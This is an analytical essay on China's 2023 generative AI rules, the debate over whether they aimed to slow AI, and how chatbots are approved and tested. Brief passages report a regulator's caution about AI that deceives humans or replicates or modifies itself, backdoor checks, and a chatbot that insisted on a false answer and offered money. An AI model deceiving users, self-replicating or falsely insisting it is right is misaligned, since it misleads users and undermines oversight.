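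The agencies also kept providers responsible for their models' answers, even when another company's software sends the questions through a programming interface (API). Toner had expected this to cause practical trouble, because it makes a developer liable for its customers' decisions about how to design an app or restrict its users. The agencies replaced the draft's undefined "generated content producer" with a term from the CAC's 2019 rules on online content. The parts of the draft that survived best were those most like earlier content rules. Rogier Creemers, a China specialist at Leiden University, had pointed out this resemblance in the draft's bans, liability and security requirements in DigiChina's collection.

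### A guarantee nobody could give

The most important change concerned training data. A large language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it collected automatically from the web, and nobody has marked which sentences are true. Someone reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 33,000 years to read an illustrative training set of one trillion words, without checking any facts. Software can remove spam and some known falsehoods, but to guarantee that the rest was true, a developer would have needed a reliable way to check facts automatically, which did not exist.

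More staff would not have solved the problem, because novels are not true and a news report can be accurate when published but wrong a year later. The required properties also conflict, since a diverse collection of writing on a disputed question contains contradictory claims.

A chatbot trained only on true data would still sometimes give false answers. Kimball Chen explained in DigiChina's collection that these models learn patterns in text without any inherent understanding of truth. A model that has learned only true sentences about two scientists can still credit one with the other's discovery. The draft's separate requirement that all answers be true and accurate was therefore also impossible to meet.

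If the CAC had enforced Article 7 literally, a developer such as Baidu could have trained a much weaker model on a small, carefully checked collection of texts, or kept its better models from the public and lost the income and user feedback. Toner thought Chinese groups would most likely struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep pace with foreign competitors, although she acknowledged that the rule might push them to build better filters.

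Smaller companies would have faced another difficulty because many of them build on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Sun and Zeng point out that the makers of these models often do not fully disclose their training data, and that several groups may have modified the same model in turn. A company using such a model could not have checked the data the draft made it responsible for.

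The three-month deadline was burdensome because providers had to ensure that a forbidden answer would not come back. Fine-tuning, an adjustment to a finished model, can make such an answer rarer, but users can rephrase a question in endless ways, so no provider could promise that it would never recur. Zhang instead emphasizes the exorbitant cost of training foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which chatbots run. But the draft referred to "optimization training," which probably means fine-tuning, and that is much cheaper. The final text still lists retraining among the remedies, without the deadline or the explicit duty to prevent a repeat.

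The CAC may not have known that the rule was impossible to follow, so its impossibility does not prove that the agency wanted to cause delay. Sheehan describes an agency with plenty of experience in controlling content but limited technical expertise. He cites a Wall Street Journal report on an earlier meeting at which officials understood so little about ByteDance's algorithms that the company's staff resorted to explaining them with metaphors. The draft also seems to have come from a different CAC bureau than the algorithm and deep synthesis rules.

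Officials may also never have planned to enforce the clause literally. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, expected the rules to work at first mainly as a deterrent, forcing companies to find ways to keep their chatbots politically acceptable. Under either explanation, the clause's harshness is poor evidence that the CAC wanted slower progress.

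### Who pushed for the changes

The evidence is best for Chinese scholars and researchers, because they made their proposals in public. Singer and Sheehan describe roundtables and articles that suggested specific ways to soften the draft, and they find many of these suggestions in the final text. Sun and Zeng report that seven Chinese scholars proposed requiring security assessments only for services that could sway or mobilize the public, and Article 17 does this. MERICS reports that Chinese AI experts had called for major changes to the data clauses, and the agencies made such changes. The law firm Han Kun (2023), where Duan and colleagues work, also published suggestions in May.

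A match between the scholars' proposals and the final text does not prove influence, since officials may have reached the same conclusion on their own or heard it from several groups. Not all of the proposals were adopted, either. The final text contains nothing like Wang Liming's proposal to borrow from medical liability, although its duty to take effective measures is a step in that direction. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese legal scholar, summed up the pro-development argument in the phrase "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Her article appeared the day after the rules did, so it is evidence of how experts received them, not of what changed them.

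Corporate influence is plausible but less well documented. Singer and Sheehan report that major technology companies, notably Baidu, quietly lobbied for similar changes. Sun and Zeng also name Xiaomi and four companies known for facial recognition, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, along with research institutes attached to government ministries. They write only that several changes "appear attributable" to feedback from companies and legal experts. Neither account traces a particular clause to a particular company. Because the companies and the scholars wanted much the same changes, the final text cannot show which of them persuaded the CAC.

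The NDRC's role is even harder to establish. It is listed second of the seven signatories, but the ministries that signed after the CAC appear in the State Council's conventional order, which puts the NDRC before the ministries of education, science, industry and public security. The signatures on the two earlier AI rules follow the same convention, with the industry ministry ahead of public security. The NDRC's position is therefore weak evidence of its influence on this text, though Singer and Sheehan treat it as a sign of the NDRC's growing power over AI policy.

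The NDRC's signature is more informative, because it had signed neither of the earlier rules. When China's antitrust regulator joined the signatories of the algorithm rules, the final version gained a clause against monopolistic practices, which Sheehan attributes to that agency. The final generative AI rules similarly gained support for chips, computing resources and public training data, which are closer to the work of an economic planner such as the NDRC than to a censor's. But the science or industry ministry could have asked for the same clauses, and the published record does not show which agency did. Zhang infers from the text that the factions favoring AI development had won an intense negotiation, but she writes only that it "appears" to be a compromise.

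The agencies signed the rules on July 10. Two days later, Premier Li Qiang met representatives of leading internet companies and the NDRC endorsed some of their technology projects, as Jia and Wang noted on July 13. With youth unemployment above 20%, the government had good reason to reassure business, but the meeting came too late to have changed the rules.

The CAC approved the measures on May 23, but it is unclear whether the text was final by then. If it was, the CAC made its concessions within two weeks of the end of the consultation, which would suggest that it did not resist them for long. If the other agencies rewrote the text afterward, they had seven weeks to do so. The official notice mentions their consent but does not give the date, so it is consistent with both possibilities.

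### Was it ordinary bargaining?

The changes made to the draft rules count against the view that Beijing deliberately slowed AI development. The agencies relaxed the main duties on training data, removed the retraining deadline and wrote the research exemption into the text. They also adopted a less burdensome security rule that scholars had proposed. A government seeking delay would probably have tightened the limits on research and training, and it had reason to reject the scholars' proposal. Abiri and Huang still find a deliberate slowdown in the final text.

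The revision is weaker evidence on whether the rules were meant to slow public deployment, because the most popular chatbots still needed an assessment. It fits caution well, since the agencies dropped duties that no company could fulfil and kept the bans that mattered most to the CAC. The new clauses supporting industry slightly favor the explanation that the government wanted to promote AI while controlling its outputs. The CAC's April draft does not, because an agency eager to promote AI would hardly have started with that draft.

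A sceptic could reply that the softening reveals little about what regulators wanted, because they often publish a harsh draft and settle for a milder text. For example, Zhang recounts that the 2017 draft of China's E-Commerce Law contained eight detailed provisions on protecting data, most of which disappeared after intensive lobbying by technology companies. In Sheehan's account, consultation and bargaining also look routine at the CAC, which circulates a text among ministries, publishes it for comment, revises it and circulates it again.

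But this routine does not always make rules milder. In the algorithm rules, the clause against monopolistic practices gave companies more duties. If MERICS is right about how unusual the 2023 amendments were, the routine cannot explain all of them.

The illustrative calculation in the first section put the probability that the government meant to slow development, rather than to be cautious, at about 22%. That figure already includes the research exemption, so only the other changes are counted here. If a government trying to slow development would have softened those duties with a probability of 0.4, and a cautious one with a probability of 0.8, the probability of an intended slowdown falls to about 12%. If bargaining softens nearly every draft, 0.7 may be a better figure than 0.4, and the probability falls only to about 20%. The sceptic's reply can therefore make the softening nearly worthless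 as evidence, but it cannot make it evidence for an intended slowdown.

The CAC gave up the data guarantee, the retraining deadline and the fines but kept the political requirements. Negotiators usually give up what they value least, which suggests that the political requirements mattered more to it. If it had mainly wanted to slow AI, it would have had most reason to keep the data guarantee, because nothing else in the draft would have held back the training of large models as much.

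Perhaps the CAC did want delay and stronger agencies overruled it. If so, the bargaining would obscure the CAC's intentions but still show what the Chinese state as a whole decided. It would also be evidence against a secret decision by the top leadership to slow AI, since ministries would have taken a considerable risk by bargaining away a policy Xi had personally backed, as he had backed the tutoring rules.

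The sceptic's better argument is that the final text was vague. It required companies to take "effective measures", which let the regulator decide what counted as effective, and technical standards came only later. The CAC could no longer cite a written guarantee that no company could keep, but it could still delay a chatbot's release until its officials were satisfied with the answers.

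## The 2023 claim of deliberate deceleration and its critics

Gilad Abiri and Yue Huang both taught law at Chinese universities when they published their argument in the fall of 2023. They were writing about the final Interim Measures, so the softer wording of July had not changed their minds. The argument of Abiri and Huang has seven steps:

1. Liability depends on outcomes. The rules forbid certain results without telling companies how to avoid them, and they contain no safe harbor, an exemption for companies that took reasonable care.
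2. The rules reach widely. They cover foreign services as well as Chinese ones, whether people in China use them directly or through another company's software.
3. Providers have further preventive duties, such as retraining a model that has produced illegal content, stating whom a service is for and guarding against addiction.
4. Chinese regulators have shown similar caution toward online platforms, the sharing economy, live streaming and digital finance.
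5. A recent meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's group of about two dozen top leaders, stressed the need to avoid the risks of generative AI while using it for growth.
6. The authorities therefore intended to slow the development and deployment of generative AI, mainly for domestic political reasons.
7. Their decision gives the rest of the world a respite from a "race to the bottom," in which developers compete on speed and neglect safety.

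Abiri and Huang become more confident over the course of their paper. In the introduction, they write that a slowdown "may well be" what regulators intend. Later they find "a clear intent," and in the conclusion they write that China "is deliberately decelerating" the technology. In between, they add more detail about the rules, but they never quote an official who wanted slower progress.

### Do "effective measures" mean strict liability?

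Strict liability holds a company responsible for a harm however careful it was, while fault-based liability does so only if the company was careless or acted deliberately. The Interim Measures require providers to take "effective measures" to make answers more accurate, and Abiri and Huang argue that effectiveness in Chinese law is often judged by results. Their example is the law on noise pollution, which requires anyone who emits noise to take effective measures to prevent and reduce it. On their reading, a factory that installs expensive soundproofing but still disturbs the neighbors has not complied.

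Zhang reads the same change of wording in the opposite way, as a move toward "a more negligence-based standard."

The text supports Zhang on accuracy, because it requires companies to improve their chatbots' accuracy but not to guarantee it. Abiri and Huang later describe the new standards as relative and no longer absolute. Noise is also an awkward comparison, because an inspector can measure decibels but has no instrument for measuring a chatbot's truthfulness. Abiri and Huang quote the noise law but cite no court decision that applied it the way they describe.

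Chinese courts have since ruled on several related cases and have disagreed about copyright. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two lawsuits over images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. A Guangzhou court found that a company had infringed copyright simply because its website generated pictures that closely resembled the character, and it considered the company's fault only when setting damages. A Hangzhou court held that a provider cannot fully control what its model generates and has no general duty to screen everything in advance, but it still ruled against the company for failing to take reasonable care. The facts also differed, since users of the Hangzhou service had uploaded the Ultraman pictures themselves. In a third case, in November 2025, a Shanghai court cleared a platform that had set up a complaint channel and put copyright clauses in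 its user agreement, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026).

The most direct test of liability for inaccurate answers began in June 2025, when a user asked a chatbot about university admissions. It gave the wrong address for a campus, insisted it was right, promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong and invited the user to sue. The user sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim around the turn of the year. The court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so strict product liability did not apply, and the user had to prove both fault and actual harm. The court also warned that strict liability could hinder innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, describes the courts' approach as strict on illegal content and pragmatic on accuracy.

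Abiri and Huang were therefore more accurate about forbidden content than about factual mistakes. But a government that mainly wanted to control content would make the same distinction. These rulings are only weak evidence of what the drafters intended in 2023, since the rulings came later and do not bind other Chinese courts. The CAC can also act against a company regardless of what a civil court decides about damages.

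### Foreign services and other industries

The wide jurisdiction is weak support for the argument, because Abiri and Huang explain it by two aims unrelated to slowing Chinese AI. The first is to reduce China's reliance on foreign platforms. They compare this with the blocking of Google and YouTube, which made room for Chinese alternatives. A rule that kept out OpenAI would similarly give Baidu more customers. The second aim is to ensure that foreign companies serving China do so reliably, after many Chinese ChatGPT accounts were reportedly deactivated.

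Abiri and Huang also read "the public" broadly. In other Chinese laws the term covers companies as well as individuals, so the rules would apply to a model on sale to any business that signs up. Zhang treats services for businesses as exempt. If they are right, the rules are more burdensome than she thinks, but a laboratory that releases nothing is still exempt.

The additional preventive duties mostly concern finished services. Stating whom a chatbot is for costs a company almost nothing. Retraining a model costs more, but a company has to do it only after the model has produced something illegal.

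The rules that Abiri and Huang quote in their footnotes on the pattern across industries mostly concern privacy and content. One forbids network operators to leak personal data, another forbids ride-hailing companies to spread prohibited information through their apps, and a third commits the state to promoting socialist values online. These rules show that Chinese regulators police what companies publish and how they handle data, but not that regulators wanted these industries to grow more slowly.

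Abiri and Huang's history of Chinese internet regulation also complicates their argument. They describe an early period, which Chinese scholars call the "illegal rise," when the government tolerated and sometimes supported companies that tested legal limits, before it later imposed control. Generative AI was still new in 2023, so this history suggests that the government would have tolerated it. They respond that officials act early when the political stakes are unusually high, as they did with the Zero COVID policy. But they add that this policy ended quickly once the political principle behind it changed. Any respite for other countries might end the same way, so they could hardly plan around it.

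### What Chinese leaders said in spring 2023

Abiri and Huang support their claim about the Politburo with a footnote containing only "Id.," legal shorthand for the source just cited. The previous footnote is also "Id.," and the one before that cites another part of their own article. They almost certainly meant the meeting of April 28, 2023, which produced the first Politburo statement to mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), a more powerful form of AI than today's.

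Translators have given different emphases to the statement's one sentence on the subject. In the version by Jiang and Feng of the South China Morning Post, China should support both AGI and innovation while taking "risk prevention into account." ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’S S&T Policy Renaissance* translates this as "prioritizing risk prevention," which sounds more cautious. Even that version mentions risk prevention after development and innovation, in a passage about technological self-reliance and charging stations for electric cars. A week later, Xi urged the country to modernize its industry by seizing the opportunities of AI, Pan reported in *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence*.

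Abiri and Huang call the April statement "a stark shift" from 2018, when Xi described AI as a pivotal technology. But they also report that he asked for laws and ethical standards on the same occasion.

A meeting they do not mention offers better evidence for their claim about domestic politics. On May 30, 2023, Xi chaired a Party meeting that called for safeguarding political security and improving the security governance of internet data and AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023). This shows that top leaders regarded AI partly as a political danger, but not that they wanted less of it, because they could protect the Party by controlling what chatbots said. Six weeks later, the agencies signed rules milder than the April draft.

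### Did officials want delay or only expect it?

Abiri and Huang acknowledge that the rules will slow generative AI, then suggest that regulators may have wanted this. Between these two claims, they do not show that officials rejected an equally good rule that would have caused less delay. When they write that regulators "are choosing caution over growth," they describe people who accept slower growth as a side effect of caution.

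Several facts in their own article suggest that the regulation was not meant to slow development. It reports that Baidu, Alibaba and other companies had "robust backing from the Chinese government" and were trying to overtake their American rivals. It lists the clauses on data, retraining and users' identities that the agencies relaxed, and notes the exemption for organizations that do not serve the public. It also treats the narrower requirement for security assessments as a sign of heightened attention to political risk, which is a good argument that the aim was content control, since the requirement would cover a service like ChatGPT but perhaps not a travel planner.

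The scholars Abiri and Huang place closest to the government had similar worries. Liu Yanhong, an influential professor of criminal law, warned that ChatGPT could produce false information that escaped monitoring, reinforce users' biases and contribute to social unrest. She also thought its falsehoods would be hard or expensive to check. In Abiri and Huang's summary, she does not object to the speed of progress.

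They could reply that a state can both support an industry and restrain it, as governments do when they subsidize fishing fleets and limit the catch. But a catch limit restricts fishing itself, whereas the Interim Measures exempt the laboratory work that makes models more capable.

A Chinese slowdown would give other countries the respite Abiri and Huang describe only if their governments noticed it, believed it and expected it to last. Abiri and Huang concede that China would be granting this respite inadvertently, so Beijing would have made no promise to continue it. Zhang reads the same rules as lenient and concludes that they could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. If she is right, the rules would push other countries to move faster.

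### A slowdown of public launches

The argument is much stronger if it covers only the deployment of AI, not its development. Beijing might have wanted to hold chatbots back while it learned how they affected public opinion. Making providers responsible for every answer, setting vague standards and requiring an assessment before launch would all serve that aim. The research exemption, the state funding and the softer clauses on training data would no longer count against the argument.

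Zhang disagrees with Abiri and Huang, but she supplies some of the best evidence for this version. Lawyers told clients that the new security assessment was notably stricter than the usual one for online services and took a long time. Shortly before the rules took effect, Apple removed about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese app store, which Zhang says officials ordered it to do. In January 2024, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said that Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models and that only about 40 had approval. Some of the others may not have needed it, since companies can use a model internally without approval.

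Censorship explains all of this equally well. A regulator who cared only about chatbots' answers would also have removed unchecked apps and held models back until they passed. The deployment version would have more support if officials had delayed chatbots that already met the content standards or limited how many they would approve, but Abiri and Huang give no example of either. The CAC also cleared 11 companies by August 31, 2023, about two weeks after the rules took effect, which doesn't fit well with a policy of long delay.

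This repair costs them most of their conclusion, because it would give American laboratories little reason to relax.

### Zhang's case for a signal of support

Zhang relies on the American legal scholar Richard McAdams's theory that laws change behavior partly through punishment, but also by informing people of what others want and giving them a common plan to follow. Zhang thinks these effects are especially strong in China, where officials and judges look to their superiors for guidance when a law is vague.

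In one of her examples, Chinese law barred foreigners from investing in much of the internet industry, so companies raised foreign capital through offshore firms tied to the Chinese business by contracts. Nobody knew whether this was legal. A 2015 draft law proposed stricter controls on the practice, but legislators left the subject out of the final law in 2019, and many investors took this to mean the practice was allowed.

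Zhang reads the softening of the generative AI rules in the same way. The technology crackdown had wiped more than $1 trillion off the market value of Chinese companies, and the CAC's interest in AI had made investors wary. The milder final text signaled to them that the supporters of development had won, and it was more credible than a speech because several agencies had to agree on it. It also signaled to regulators and courts that they should be lenient with AI companies.

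She argues that the rules gave the public little protection in return. They largely repeat older laws. For example, they require companies to respect intellectual property when training models but don't define what counts as infringement, which is what companies and artists disagree about.

The rules also call on ministries, companies, universities and other bodies to work together. Zhang sees this provision as industrial policy in legal form. By late August 2023, the city of Beijing had released 59 training datasets from 26 organizations. In 2024, at least 17 city governments reportedly promised vouchers to help AI startups pay for computing power.

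Courts seemed to follow the same policy. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright protection to a picture that a user had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The presiding judge said in an interview that such protection would encourage people to create with AI.

Zhang worries about the leniency she describes. Security assessments focus on content, so they provide little information about other dangers, and the rules leave industrial uses, experiments and research largely alone. Fierce competition gives companies a reason to neglect safety. She reports that some leading Chinese models, comparable to GPT-3.5, had not been rigorously tested for dangerous capabilities. She thinks Beijing would probably act forcefully once a danger became obvious, but by then it might be too late to undo the damage. She compares this with the government's late responses to COVID-19,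 the energy shortages of 2021 and the property crisis.

### Objections to Zhang

Zhang, much like Abiri and Huang, mistakenly infers a purpose from an effect. The final text may well have reassured investors, but it could have done so even if every agency had simply been bargaining over its own concerns. Her theory is also hard to refute because she treats both what a law contains and what it omits as signals.

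The timing weakens her evidence of coordination. In 2022, Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted laws to promote AI, and the national plan to build data centers in western China began. Beijing announced its program for training data in May 2023, two months before the final rules. The Interim Measures may have endorsed this effort, but it was already under way.

She may also underrate the protection the rules offer. She wrote in early 2024 that nobody had yet used China's AI laws to hold a company accountable for an infringement. The Ultraman cases show that AI companies can lose in court, although those were copyright claims. Liang expects judges to rely increasingly on the Interim Measures when they decide whether a provider took reasonable care. If they do, a vague duty from 2023 could help plaintiffs years later.

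Zhang admits that "interim" rules are a weak commitment. Investors who remembered the sudden crackdown of 2020 had reason to discount the signal.

### Strict about content, lenient about industry

Zhang describes a "bifurcated approach" that combines strict information control with industry-friendly rules. In her conclusion she goes further and writes that, in practice, the authorities have put development ahead of strict information control. Her first description fits the final text better, because the agencies relaxed the technical duties and kept the political ones. Kawashima also emphasizes the shift from a highly controlling draft to a final text with much more concern for innovation.

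Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) write in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* that China's written requirements are perhaps more onerous than those of the European Union or the United States, but that enforcement is relatively lax. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba have to comply fully, while officials informally give smaller innovative companies some leeway as long as they do not have a large public presence. Such leniency is to be expected from a government that worries about public opinion, since a chatbot with few users can influence few people.

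Chun and colleagues also argue that registration shows how central regulation can slow innovation. They contrast the roughly 70 large language models registered in China by March 2024 with more than 500,000 on Hugging Face, an American website for sharing models. But anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, including a slightly altered copy of another, whereas the Chinese figure counts models that passed an official procedure. The comparison is therefore almost no help in estimating how much innovation the procedure prevented.

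An Asia Times article published soon after the rules took effect takes a different middle view, calling the softer wording a "red herring" for anyone trying to predict Chinese policy. Drafts often change after consultation, and in 2021 regulators removed explicit protections against discrimination from the draft rules on recommendation algorithms but continued to regulate the algorithms. The crackdown on technology companies may have eased, but the article treats this as separate from the government's long-standing plan to build up AI regulation. Experts were already working on a draft that could lead to a comprehensive AI law.

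This view is compatible with Zhang's account of the text, because the agencies could loosen one set of rules and still intend to write more. The two views differ mainly in what they imply about the years that followed.

### What each reading predicted

Few of these authors made dated forecasts, so the table partly draws out what their arguments implied.

| Reading | Prediction for 2024 to 2026 | Result |
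|---|---|---|
| Slowdown of development (Abiri and Huang) | China steps back from rapid AI progress | Wrong about progress |
| Slowdown of public launches (the repaired version) | Few approvals and long waits, even for chatbots that meet the standard | Early approvals point the other way |
| Signal of support (Zhang) | Lenient regulators and courts; a short-term advantage for Chinese companies | Largely right about courts; the advantage is hard to measure |
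| Strict about content, lenient about industry | Both policies continue | Right |
| No retreat from oversight (Asia Times) | More AI rules; a possible short-term chill on the industry | Right about rules; little sign of a lasting chill |

Abiri and Huang expected a slowdown, and ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains*, a newsletter article from around the end of 2023, also warned that China's regulatory framework "may stall generative AI." But generative AI did not stall in China. By June 2024, according to *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (Triolo and Schaefer 2024), China clearly had the most developers of large language models and applications outside the big American platforms and a few companies in Canada and France. MERICS later described rapid progress at every level of Chinese AI technology, although access to advanced chips remained a weakness.

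Rapid progress does not rule out an intent to slow Chinese AI, because the attempt could have failed, and the industry might have advanced even faster without the rules. The leaders' reaction to that progress is better evidence of their intent. In April 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi called for self-reliance, practical applications and the use of AI to speed up scientific research, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). If the aim had been to slow AI, the progress of the previous two years would have been a failure, and Xi would probably have asked for restraint.

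He also called for new AI laws and better monitoring of risks. That call and the 2025 regulation on labeling AI-generated content both support the prediction in Asia Times that oversight would continue. The call also fits Zhang's expectation that a comprehensive AI law could be years away.

Early evidence counted against the revised claim. Regulators had approved 11 companies in August 2023 and about 70 language models by March 2024, and lawyers told Zhang that many companies now only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. A government trying to keep chatbots scarce would be unlikely to ease the procedure within months.

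The strongest support for Zhang's predictions is the Hangzhou ruling on the wrong campus address. The judges rejected strict liability partly for the sake of innovation, much as she had expected Chinese courts to do. Her warning about late regulation is harder to assess, because a danger can build up for years before it causes an accident.

The prediction that China would combine strict content control with support for industry held up best. Tse (February 2026), in *In the News*, still described China as demanding innovation while enforcing strict rules on content and data. But this was also the safest prediction, because Beijing was already doing both before ChatGPT existed.

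## How a chatbot gets approved

The written rules require an influential chatbot to have a security assessment and an entry in the 2022 algorithm registry, which let companies launch before they filed. In practice, the CAC built a separate, stricter procedure for generative AI, in which officials test a chatbot with questions before the public can use it.

Much of what outsiders know about this procedure comes from Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, for which the pseudonymous writer interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A company usually enters its algorithm in the old registry first, which is largely a formality. A public chatbot then goes through a separate filing for large models, roughly as follows:

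1. Self-assessment. The company tests its own model and training data and writes a security report. It attaches its service agreement, its rules for labeling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
2. Provincial review. The company gives the provincial CAC office test accounts, and officials question the model. If they are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds.
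3. National review. The central CAC decides whether to accept the filing. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices ran their own tests first, others that they only forwarded documents to Beijing.
4. Publication. The provincial office announces the filing, and the central CAC adds it to a national list that it updates periodically.
5. Updates. The company has ten working days to report any change to the information it filed, according to Pi and colleagues. It also has to repeat its own assessment after an important upgrade to the model.

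The lawyers disagreed about other details too, including whether companies start the process or wait for the CAC to ask. Some had heard that the CAC hired outside agencies to do the testing. One lawyer explained the confusion by saying, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Pi and colleagues also find no explicit legal basis for the in-person consultations and tests.

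Upgrades seem to face much less delay than first launches. A CAC notice reproduced in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) records only one changed filing in September and October 2026, among more than 1,200 filed services. Developers update their models far more often than that, so most new versions probably reach the public without another full review. A government trying to slow AI development would have good reason to review each new version.

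Registration is simpler, so other companies can build on a model fairly easily once it has passed. A travel website that uses Alibaba's Qwen to answer customers' questions, for example, only has to register with the local CAC office. Pi and colleagues describe this as mainly record-keeping, without substantive approval in advance. Yicai reports that 224 applications registered in the same two months, while 133 services completed a filing.

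### What companies have to test

The Interim Measures left "effective measures" undefined. On February 29, 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, filled much of that gap with a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and several AI startups helped draft it.

The document lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern illegal content, such as pornography and incitement to subversion, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of individual rights, such as defamation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply only to sensitive uses such as medical advice.

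The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), replaced most of this guidance on November 1, 2025. It keeps the same list of risks and almost all the numbers, but moves most of those numbers to an appendix of reference methods.

| Item | Requirement in both texts | Place in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 terms, updated weekly | Appendix |
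| General test questions | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks, updated monthly | Appendix |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | Appendix |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | Appendix |
| Answers to general questions | At least 90% acceptable in a sample of 1,000 | Threshold in the main text |
| Refusals of forbidden questions | At least 95% in a sample of 300 | Appendix |
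| Refusals of harmless questions | At most 5% in a sample of 300 | Appendix |
| Training data checked by hand | At least 96% of 4,000 items free of the listed risks | Appendix |
| Training data checked by software | At least 98% acceptable in a sample of a tenth of the data | Appendix |
| Any single source of data | Unusable if more than 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" | Main text |

These thresholds are much looser than the CAC's April 2023 draft, which would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true. A developer can now pass even if up to 4% of the items checked by hand contain listed risks. Ordinary factual mistakes are not among those risks, so a general-purpose chatbot faces no numerical test of accuracy.

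Political risks get the most attention. The keyword library and the questions that a model should refuse only have to cover illegal content and discrimination. The rules for copyright and personal data are less exact. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that regulators would struggle to enforce the requirements on where training data came from, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*.

### The limit on refusing harmless questions

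A chatbot cannot get approved by refusing almost every question, though that would be the easiest way to avoid forbidden answers. It would score 100% on the forbidden questions but fail the test of harmless ones, where it may refuse no more than 15 out of 300. Blocking all political questions would not work either, because the harmless questions have to cover China's political system, history and national heroes, along with subjects such as health and gender.

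This limit makes more sense if officials want people to use chatbots and get acceptable answers from them. A regulator seeking only delay would not need it, because an over-censored chatbot that few people wanted to use would serve that goal.

The limit is better evidence that officials did not want delay than that they wanted to develop AI quickly. It may make filing harder, because a filter that catches more forbidden questions usually catches more harmless ones too, and making it more precise takes time. But officials who wanted delay could simply have raised the other thresholds. The Party may also want chatbots to answer political questions because it hopes to spread its own version of history.

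In practice, companies aim higher than the written thresholds. Bit Wise reports that NetEase, a Chinese internet company that sells compliance services, advises companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show that their model refuses at least 97% of the forbidden ones, because provincial offices often demand more than the minimum. A higher refusal rate also protects against bad luck in sampling. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions overall would fail about 43% of random 300-question tests, while one that refuses 97% would fail only about 2%.

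The written tests do not seem very difficult for a good model. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,303 Chinese-language questions, most of them from a test suite that a Chinese standards institute helped create. Three AI judges, calibrated with feedback from legal experts, marked the answers. Five of the 11 international models met the threshold for acceptable answers. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 scored 98.3%, slightly above Alibaba's Qwen3 at 98.0%, while Yi-34B, an older Chinese model, scored 73.2%.

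Some models scored well partly by refusing borderline questions, and the CAC's own tests may be harder. Still, if models designed for other markets can pass, the content thresholds alone probably don't explain why filing takes months.

### What changed between the two texts

TC260's 2024 document required companies that built on someone else's foundation model to use one already filed with regulators. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama, but some Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that a company could still file a foreign model after enough fine-tuning. The 2025 standard drops this clause, along with a ban on training with information that China blocks online and a requirement to assess whether the chip supply was secure.

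A different deletion is better evidence of whether Beijing feared the technology itself. In 2024, TC260 told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. It also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. Officials may have decided to deal with these risks elsewhere. But if fear of advanced AI had been a main reason for the approval system, they would more likely have turned the passage into a test than deleted it.

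The new standard is stricter in other respects. Developers must regularly check their models for backdoors, hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. Providers of models that run on phones or other devices must install keyword filters on the device and keep safety logs. Test questions must cover every language and type of output a service offers.

Moving the numbers to an appendix may not matter much to companies. The standard was never legally binding, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark companies have to meet in practice. In April 2024, Alibaba had asked for fewer controls on training data and more on outputs. The final text goes a little way toward that request by keeping the 90% threshold for answers in the main text and putting the overall thresholds for training data in the appendix.

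### Time, cost and small companies

ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* gives the most detailed estimates of the time and cost. Its writer contacted sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, posing as a student startup that had fine-tuned Qwen. The sellers quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to handle a filing. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days, expected the CAC to take about four months, and offered a full refund if the CAC refused the filing. Reviews typically took two to five months, but a company that failed and had to start again might wait a year.

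The sellers, one of whom said the documents could exceed 500 pages in some industries, had an obvious reason to make the process sound difficult. But companies that had been through it also described it as slow and opaque. Davies, in *Communist AI?*, cites a July 2024 Financial Times report that one AI company failed its first test for unclear reasons and passed after "guessing and adjusting." Such trial and error could cause considerable delay even if no official wanted it, because a developer who does not know why a model failed cannot fix it quickly.

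According to ChinaTalk, the Wall Street Journal reported that companies prepared between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, about 7 to 23 times the 3,000 in the standard's three sets. Officials may have made tougher demands, or companies may have prepared more questions than necessary in the hope of avoiding another round of review.

Small companies probably bear a heavier burden relative to their size. A few thousand dollars is trivial for Alibaba but not for five students, and five months without a product could put a startup out of business. A startup that only calls a filed model can use the lighter registration, so ChinaTalk's argument that large and small companies face the same requirements holds only for those that file their own models. Chun and colleagues reported that officials quietly gave small companies some leeway.

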